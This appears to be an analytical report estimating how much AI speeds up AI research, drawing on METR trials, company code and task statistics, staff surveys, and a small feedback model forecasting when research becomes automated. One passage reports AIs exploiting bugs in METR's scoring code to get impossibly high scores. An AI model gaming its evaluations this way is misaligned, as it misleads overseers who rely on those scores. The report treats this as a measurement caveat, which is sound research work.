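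Deng's title presents the method as a way to find an upper bound on productivity gains. Transcripts cover only the work that people gave to the agent, and people tend to give it work that it does well. Suppose a researcher used to spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that now take two hours with an agent. The transcripts would show a fivefold speed-up, but the week's work has fallen only from 40 hours to 32, an uplift of 1.25. Transcripts also include work that nobody would have done by hand, like the extra charts in the earlier example, and counting all the hours it would have taken a person exaggerates its value.

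The second trial's lower bound and a transcript study's upper bound don't give a range for the true uplift, because they apply to different quantities. The open-source developers in the trial and the METR staff in the transcript study do different work, and neither group trains frontier models.

### Giving everyone the same task

When researchers choose the task, participants can't withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script (code that further trains an already trained model) run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

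That figure compares two AIs, so it doesn't directly measure the uplift over working without AI. To get a growth rate, a forecaster still has to guess the older model's uplift. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 2 on this task, Fable 5 gave about 3.6, and AI's contribution rose from 1 to 2.6 in the four months between the two releases, doubling every 2.9 months. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 5, the contribution rose from 4 to 8, doubling in four months. Both rates are faster than the five-month doubling that Kokotajlo assumed. But the task was making code run faster, one of the things AIs do best, and growth across a researcher's whole job may be much slower.

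### Optimising training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of how well AI optimises code without human help. The company gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

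The test measures the speed of the code, so dividing 52 by 4 doesn't show that the AI is worth 13 researchers. Nobody knows how many hours the human would need to reach 52-fold, or whether they ever would. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with the human on the same code. Those comparisons show very fast progress, with the best result doubling about every 2.7 months and going from slightly below the human's four-to-eight-hour result to far above it in under a year.

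Specialists have usually worked hard on the real training code at an AI company, which leaves much less waste to remove. The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test in this respect. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and each record builds on the last. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI estimate the work involved. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% of speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. If every 1% had taken the same amount of work, the full 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

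METR used these costs to define an expenditure horizon, which is roughly the amount of spending at which an AI stops being a cheaper source of improvements than people. An agent may find the easy improvements cheaply and then run out of ideas, after which further money is better spent on humans. METR gave six AI models the code behind the 78th record, from March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000. At METR's estimated price, human contributors would have produced a speed-up of about 4% for $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and if the estimate is off by a factor of two, the break-even point will be too.

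The expenditure horizon is more useful to a modeller than a raw score because it includes the AI's cost. An AI that matches a researcher but costs ten times as much adds little labour. The horizon's drawback is that both sides of the comparison change quickly. Prices for a given level of AI ability are falling, and each further improvement to NanoGPT probably takes more effort than the last.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports better results on a related contest, which concerns the optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the model after each batch of data. The company let 18 models work alone in 153 runs. The starting score was 3,290 and the human record was 2,600, with lower scores being better. These were some of the best runs:

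| Model | Best score | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap on the first day and took more than a week to close another 41%. None of the models reached the human record.

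These results are compatible with METR's because the agents had different starting points. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record and mostly had to reproduce improvements people had already made, while METR's had to improve code that was already close to the best anyone had written. Contestants also publish their solutions, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Frontier research is more like METR's test, since researchers have already made the easy improvements and nobody has published the next one.

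### From small models to frontier models

All these optimisation tests use small models because experiments on them need little computing power. Fable 5 ran 811 experiments in its best run for Prime Intellect. An AI company can't run 811 full-scale training experiments in nine days, so an agent working at the frontier would have to choose its experiments much more carefully. Persistence helps more in tests on small models than in frontier research, and these tests probably understate how much a shortage of computing power would hold an AI researcher back.

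A second difficulty is that a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Anthropic ran into this problem in an April 2026 project on whether a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored methods on a scale where 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Teams of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

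The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings, so this test covered more of the research process than a test of making a script faster. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If success at small scale often fails to transfer, a model that counts each small-scale success as a full unit of AI progress will overestimate the feedback. How often it fails to transfer is unknown, and one project isn't enough to estimate it.

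### Work that passes the tests

Automatic scoring makes these experiments cheap to run, but it doesn't always show whether the work is good. In METR's March 2026 study, maintainers would have rejected half of the test-passing changes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. METR had earlier found that such code often fell short on test coverage, formatting and general quality.

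How much this reduces uplift depends on how hard the rejected changes are to repair. Suppose a change takes a person two hours by hand, or 15 minutes to request from an AI and check. If every change is acceptable, the uplift is 8. If half are unusable and the person has to start again, the average time rises to 75 minutes and the uplift falls to 1.6. If each bad change instead needs only 30 minutes of repairs, the uplift is 4. METR's finding doesn't show which of these cases is typical, because it covers only changes that agents produced without human feedback, and an agent that gets a reviewer's comments may fix the problem in minutes.

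AIs may also cheat when a computer scores their work. In June 2025 METR reported that AIs were exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores without solving the problem. Optimisation tests are vulnerable to this because the AI is trying to push a single number as far as it can. Correctness checks like Anthropic's reduce the risk, but only for the kinds of cheating that someone anticipated.

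### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to test judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

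Anthropic chose these moments because the human had done badly, so 64% doesn't mean that the AI has better judgement than a researcher. On another 127 moments, where the human's next move was strong, models had the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were like the first set and the rest were like the second, the AI would beat the human about 24% of the time. In that case, letting the AI make every decision would make research worse. It could still help a lot as an adviser if researchers can tell when its suggestion is better than their own.

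With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the 13-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The judge also came from the same family as the models it was judging and may share their preferences. It was given the outcome of the session, but could only estimate what would have happened if the researcher had followed the AI's suggestion. The test covers single steps in an investigation that a human had already chosen, and leaves out larger decisions, such as picking or abandoning a research programme, whose results may take months to appear. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment that comes closer to testing such decisions, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases outperformed human experts.

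### Comparisons with skilled humans

The November 2026 evaluations by Kinniment and colleagues tested models on both coding and tasks that require judgement, and the models were still better at coding, according to Newsroom America. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents inside AI companies. Those agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in optimising code or rebuilding an existing program, but they were much weaker on problems that needed strategic judgement.

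Matching a skilled human on a test doesn't mean that AI can replace one at work. The people in METR's tests have no history with the project, while a company's own researchers have months of experience with its code and its failed experiments. The people in the first METR trial had such experience, and AI slowed them down. The tools have improved a lot since then, but no trial has repeated the comparison with 2026 models and full cooperation from the developers.

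On work that is harder to score, the evidence that AI is improving is mostly ratings. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's staff still found none of the results useful. A rating like this can't go directly into a timeline model, because nobody knows how much faster research would go if AI moved from below the bar to above it.

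Greenblatt describes agents as best at software tasks that are easy to verify and need little original thinking. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether properties like these explain which tasks AIs find hard, by having GPT-5.4 grade METR's tasks on various properties and comparing the grades with AIs' performance. The results made its author more doubtful that simple, measurable properties can describe where AIs are strong. If that doubt is right, forecasters can't estimate how much AI helps with research from the share of tasks that are easy to check, and have to test each kind of work separately. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November evaluations, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so modellers who treat research taste as a separate skill will still have to guess how fast it improves.

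## Estimating the speed-up from company records and surveys

Outsiders mostly have to test AI on small tasks with public models, while AI companies have records of frontier research, including work done with unreleased models. But companies tend to count what is easy to count, such as lines of code, and they choose which figures to publish. Estimating the pace of AI progress from those figures takes two conversions, first to researcher uplift and then to the overall R&D speed-up.

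### Anthropic's code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code. Anthropic considers 80% conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the rest of the code includes files that programs generate automatically. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

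The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If an engineer has Claude write every line but spends as long checking the code as typing it would have taken, the share is 100% and the uplift is 1, meaning no speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, and adds that people may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do.

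A later Anthropic figure is also hard to convert into an uplift. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. If that 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the uplift would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. But Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true uplift could be much higher.

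The amount of code per person is more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It reached 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. These are averages over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few prolific people could account for much of the increase. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

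Code quality does not seem to have collapsed. Many Anthropic staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude judged those sessions, so the 76% figure is less reliable than the upward trend.

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to it than that. People also have to review all this code, and Anthropic says that this review has become a bottleneck.

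### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has published success rates on real research tasks, which track research progress more closely than lines of code do. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, which is code for running finished models.

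An agent with a given success rate saves more time when delegating a task and checking the result are quick. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, delegating and checking take half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Average time per task | Uplift on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March average) | 2.8 hours | 1.07 |
| 46% (October average) | 2.1 hours | 1.42 |
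| 25% (inference coding) | 2.75 hours | 1.09 |
| 79% (checking training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.65 |

In this example, doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved, because at 23% checking the agent's work takes most of the time that its successes save. Real uplift is probably higher than in the table, because a researcher can often rescue a failed attempt with a hint and can do other work while the agent runs.

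The 46% applies only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They presumably hold back many tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rate for all research tasks of that length would be lower. But the rise from 23% to 46% could understate the improvement if researchers delegate harder work as agents get better.

OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) measures success up to July using an AI classifier that judged each session, leaving out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Agents were doing more of every type of research work than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output.

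OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026, its researchers' agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total. An agent that takes eight hours over a one-hour job adds a full day to that count, so the ratio does not mean that agents did 3.1 times as much research as people. The median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices, was more than $600 in August and $2,400 in October.

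Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that OpenAI's median researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. Token counts are a poor measure of useful work, since OpenAI's legal staff are presumably not doing 13 times as much legal work.

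The number of experiments is a better measure, and at OpenAI the number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without AI help. There is some evidence that agents also save time outside coding. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen.

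### Staff surveys

The most direct way to estimate researcher uplift is to ask researchers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated the uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 at a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5. In March, the company polled 130 employees across its research teams about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was about 4.

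The March question was how much more people produced than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording excludes some of the extra work that people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than reported, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the definition.

Greenblatt's own estimate in April was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he had low confidence in both. He thought the estimates of Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully were closer to 1.5 than to 4. He would rather survey a few people who understand the different definitions of uplift than a representative sample of people who don't. But such a group might share his assumptions, so other forecasters could reasonably trust its answers less.

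METR's May 2026 survey estimated uplift at 1.4 to 2. Its respondents were a wide range of engineers and researchers, so they probably had less access to unreleased models than Anthropic's staff, and the two surveys could differ even if both were accurate. Both estimates are probably too high, though, because developers in METR's first randomised trial reported a gain when AI was slowing them down.

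Another Anthropic survey also makes 4 look high. Todd reports that the company asked 18 researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around the model, and Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if the researchers discussed the question further. A fourfold speed-up of everything a researcher does, including meetings and thinking, would be surprising from a model that most of them didn't consider equal to a new hire, although a tool can make experts much faster without being able to replace a beginner.

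### From code output to researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated uplift without relying on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. He started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and treated research as a combination of coding and everything else:

Research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. This gives an uplift of 2.83 if other work stays the same.

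The formula is Cobb-Douglas, which assumes that researchers go on spending half their time coding however fast it becomes. In reality they might shift their time. If code and other work are complements, cheap code leaves them short of good ideas and careful analysis, so they code less. If the two are substitutes, they code more. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with the more general CES formula, in which σ now measures how easily code can stand in for a researcher's other work. These are his results:

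| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because the amount of code is already known and two effects offset each other. With complements, people spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive for them to produce eight times as much code. The extra code is worth little by itself, but they spend the freed time on the work that was holding them back. With substitutes, people move nearly all their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code. Each extra line is worth more, but they do less of everything else.

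The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Kwa shows that, near σ = 1, changing σ has no effect on the uplift when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.39, which is close to 8. If code output had risen 20-fold, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 would increase the estimated uplift by 17%, compared with 1% at 8-fold. The argument will therefore become less robust as Anthropic's code output grows.

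Kwa also rules out the most extreme complementarity. If every unit of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even infinitely fast coding could at most double code output, because researchers would run out of time for the other work. Values of σ below 0.5 would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding, which he finds implausible. Anthropic could narrow the range of σ further by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

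The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. An eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 1.87 if β is 30% and 4.29 if it is 70%. The uplift exceeds 2 only if β is more than a third. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β, and a survey of how researchers worked in 2024 would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

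### Verbose code, useless code and wasted time

The calculations above treat today's code as equivalent to the code people wrote before AI, which it probably isn't. AI may speed up writing routine scripts far more than writing the code for a large training run. Kwa modelled this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assuming that the speed-up for the high-stakes part is the cube root of the speed-up for the low-stakes part. If the two parts originally took equal time, low-stakes coding becomes 22.6 times as fast, high-stakes coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, and researcher uplift falls to 2.49. Across the range of splits he finds plausible, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

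AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI added 1.83 times as many lines when they had access (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the 8-fold rise in lines by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise in real code, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the eightfold figure by more than about a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and from what he has heard, the newer models are not much more verbose. If so, most of the later rise to 8 times is real. But he points out that researchers who get a lot of help from AI may stop reading the code and so not notice if it becomes bloated. Anthropic could easily test this by having an AI delete every unnecessary line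 from samples of old and new code, then comparing how much remains.

Some new code works well but contributes little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. The CES formula partly accounts for this, because extra code loses value quickly when σ is low. But people may write more of this low-value code than the formula predicts, and Kwa suggests it could be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

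The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most advances research. They may instead write code because directing an AI is fun, or because their organisation encourages it. Kwa considers this a serious problem that probably gets worse as uplift rises. Anthropic's contributors also include people who build products, and more product code would not speed up research.

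Two moderate corrections would bring the estimate well below 2. Nate Rush of METR suggested in a comment on Kwa's draft that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. Real code output would then have risen only 2.7-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.63. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible, but thought Kwa was drawing too strong a conclusion from a single metric.

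The uplift may also be higher, because the basic calculation assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely. The evidence supports a wider range than that, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how verbose its code is, how much of the code is useful, or how much time its researchers used to spend coding.

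### From researcher uplift to AI progress

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Kwa raises researcher uplift to the power 0.55 to get the overall R&D speed-up, while Greenblatt applies that gain only to the two thirds of progress that he credits to better algorithms. The two methods give:

| Researcher uplift | Speed-up by Kwa's method | Speed-up by Greenblatt's method |
|---|---|---|
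| 1.55 (Greenblatt's estimate, April 2026) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2 (top of METR's survey range) | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's basic calculation) | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 4 (Anthropic's March poll) | 2.14 | 1.76 |

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview put the acceleration "well short of" an AI-driven doubling of the company's overall pace. This does not contradict Kwa's claim that researchers are more than twice as productive, because researcher productivity and overall pace are different quantities. An uplift of 2.83 in productivity gives an overall speed-up of at most 1.77, and a doubling requires an uplift of about 3.5 by Kwa's method. Anthropic also made its statement before the second quarter's code figures existed. The first quarter's 5.8-fold rise gives an uplift of 2.4 and a speed-up of about 1.6, or 1.4 by Greenblatt's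 method.

The uplift needed for a doubling is still disputed. Under Kwa's method, it is only 2.7 if the labour exponent is 0.7, but 10 if the exponent is 0.3. Anthropic stated that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it was observing. That looks extreme next to its own poll result of 4, which would put the required uplift at about 40. It looks more plausible if the true uplift was about 2 and the exponent is 0.3, because the required uplift under Greenblatt's method is then 21. This is only one possible explanation, as Anthropic has not published its method.

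AI progress can be more than twice as fast as before even if the estimated speed-up is below 2, because these calculations isolate the contribution of AI assistance while computing power is growing too. If compute grew 8-fold over two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be 5.1 times as fast under Kwa's formula, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of 2. Only acceleration that AI plausibly caused counts toward Anthropic's policy threshold, so progress could become very fast before the threshold is reached.

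The capability trend alone doesn't show how much AI is helping either. Todd writes that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Todd also doubts that AI assistance caused the jump, because earlier models provided too little uplift, and instead suspects an unusually large training run or chance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but linked it to reasoning models, which changed how companies train and use AI.

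Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the jump, earlier models would have been responsible, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic has the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

### Public discoveries

If AI makes research faster, discoveries should also come faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, compares discovery rates before and after January 2026 in computer security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation. Counting all discoveries avoids having to decide how much credit AI deserves for each one.

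Disclosures of software vulnerabilities have risen sharply in 2026. Developers of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of those 39. Over the same periods, the count for the Firefox browser rose from 210 to 342. The number of flaws that attackers exploit has increased much less. One database recorded 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Some of the extra discoveries may matter little, but attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so more of them may still be exploited later.

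In mathematics, monthly submissions in combinatorics to one preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but papers are a poor measure of discovery. Cunningham and Rush also checked established lists of open problems and found three that mathematicians had solved with AI during 2026, which they called weak evidence of acceleration. The acceleration seems clearer for the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the records are too poorly dated for a reliable comparison with earlier years.

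They found no clear acceleration in the third area, which is the closest to AI research. They examined seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. In one of these, the NanoGPT speedrun, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program Stockfish has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in that rate. An AI system set the latest acknowledged record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

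A speed-up of the size that company records imply could easily go unnoticed in these series. Gurobi, which makes optimisation software, reported annual gains of between 0.6% and 13.1% from 2022 to 2025. With that much variation, one year of progress at 1.5 times the normal rate would not stand out. A fivefold acceleration would be hard to miss, so the lack of any visible change is evidence against very large effects on public work of this kind.

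Companies may be keeping some discoveries secret. The few discoveries they have announced vary widely in importance. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one component of the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made text generation over 15% more efficient.

Public contestants may also have weaker tools than company researchers. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models, and at first it didn't tell users when the limits applied. Cunningham and Rush consider other explanations too, including heavier spending on finding vulnerabilities and differences in how well AI suits each field. Until someone separates these causes, forecasters can infer little about algorithmic efficiency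 from the security boom.

The main estimates, with the direction in which each is probably wrong, are:

| Source | Quantity measured | Value | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | Slightly low as a share; doesn't measure speed |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per contributor, relative to 2021–2024 | 8 times | Too high as a measure of productivity |
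| OpenAI, October 2026 | Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 46% | Too high for all research tasks, since staff choose what to delegate |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agent running time per unit of human working time | 3.1 | Too high as a measure of added labour |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | Self-reported researcher uplift | About 4 | Too high |
| METR survey, May 2026 | Self-reported uplift | 1.4 to 2 | Probably too high for its respondents; may be too low for frontier companies |
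| Redwood Research, April 2026 | Greenblatt's judgement of researcher uplift | About 1.55 | Unclear; too low for later models |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Researcher uplift inferred from code output | 2.83, central estimate 2.5 | Too high if code is verbose or of little use; too low if AI helps outside coding |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Overall R&D speed-up | 1.77 | Too high if larger training runs drive part of progress |
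| METR, August 2026 | Change in the pace of public algorithm optimisation | No clear acceleration | Too low if companies keep their discoveries secret |

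## Adding feedback with a small number of parameters

Extending a trend unchanged assumes that any extra help from AI will balance whatever makes research harder. In a February 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa replaced that assumption with two equations that form a feedback loop. Automation speeds up the search for better algorithms, and better algorithms, together with more computing power, let AI automate more of the research. Kwa took every component from earlier forecasting work and spent about 15 hours on the project. He wanted a model easier to understand than the much larger AI Futures Model, and he made several of its assumptions deliberately cautious.

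### From automation to faster research

Suppose AI can do a fraction f of the tasks in AI research, and does them so fast that nobody has to wait for the results. The human researchers then all move to the remaining tasks. If half the tasks remain, each one gets twice as much human labour as before. In general:

Labour speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Under Amdahl's law, automating 50% of tasks gives a speed-up of 2, 90% gives 10, and 99% gives 100. Going from 98% to 99% raises the speed-up from 50 to 100, which adds about as much labour as all the automation before it.

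In Kwa's model, this speed-up is equivalent to hiring more people. A company that has automated 90% of its research tasks has as much labour as one with ten times the researchers and no AI. But ten times as many researchers don't make discoveries ten times as fast, so the model raises labour to a small power:

Yearly gain in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

- S is algorithmic efficiency.
- L is human research labour.
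- C is computing power.
- α and ζ are the elasticities of research output to labour and to compute.
- β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

If β is 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, research output has to rise by 57% each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. If β is 1, research output has to double.

### From better AI to automation

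The other equation gives the automated fraction. Kwa writes it as an S-shaped logistic curve, which is equivalent to:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. Kwa calls v the automation velocity. A higher v means the same gain in capability automates more work. He states his assumptions in terms of 1/v, so higher values mean slower automation. At 1/v = 2.85, the middle of his range, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 17 times as much effective compute.

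Kwa chose a logistic curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1. It also matches his intuition that, once AI does more than half the work, each further unit of progress automates a constant share of the remaining work.

The left side of the equation, f ÷ (1 − f), equals the labour speed-up minus 1. The three-parameter model extrapolates a similar quantity, but only for coding. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, then with Kwa's middle value of v, (uplift − 1) doubles about every nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding corresponds to the fast end of Kwa's range.

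### The inputs

Kwa describes his values as "basically educated guesses", which he got from other timeline models and from asking people.

| Input | Value or range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | Guess; Kwa calls estimates of algorithmic progress highly uncertain |
| Fraction automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% | Guess that AI gave an uplift of 1.33 to 2 |
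| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 | Guess; Kwa's colleague David Rein prefers 2.1 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the elasticities, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Guess |
| Sum of the elasticities, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Guess |
| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.3 to 1 | Guess |

The model also needs paths for compute and human labour. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The near-term compute path agrees with Epoch AI's estimates, and the later path approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

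### A hand calculation

The automation equation alone is enough for a rough version of the forecast. This hand calculation, which is not Kwa's, assumes that efficiency keeps growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. It starts in January 2026 with 37.5% of research automated, the middle of Kwa's range.

As automation rises from 37.5% to 99%, f ÷ (1 − f) rises from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165. With 1/v at 2.85, effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about 2 million. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes 5.7 years.

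| Automated share | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | April 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 90% | August 2027 | January 2029 | June 2030 |
| 99% | December 2028 | September 2031 | May 2034 |

The wait for 99% automation is 3 years at the fast end of the range and 8.4 years at the slow end. The starting fraction matters much less, since beginning at 25% instead of 50% delays the middle date by about 15 months. Nearly half of the wait in every column comes after 90% automation, so using 90% as the milestone would give a much earlier date from the same assumptions.

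### What the full model adds

In the full model, automation speeds up research, which makes the date earlier. Slower growth in compute after 2029 and the increasing difficulty of finding improvements make it later, and together they have the larger effect. Another hand calculation, which steps both equations forward with every input at the middle of its range, reaches 99% around the start of 2033, more than a year later than the simple version. Efficiency growth falls from 5-fold a year in 2026 to about 2.7-fold in 2032, despite the automation.

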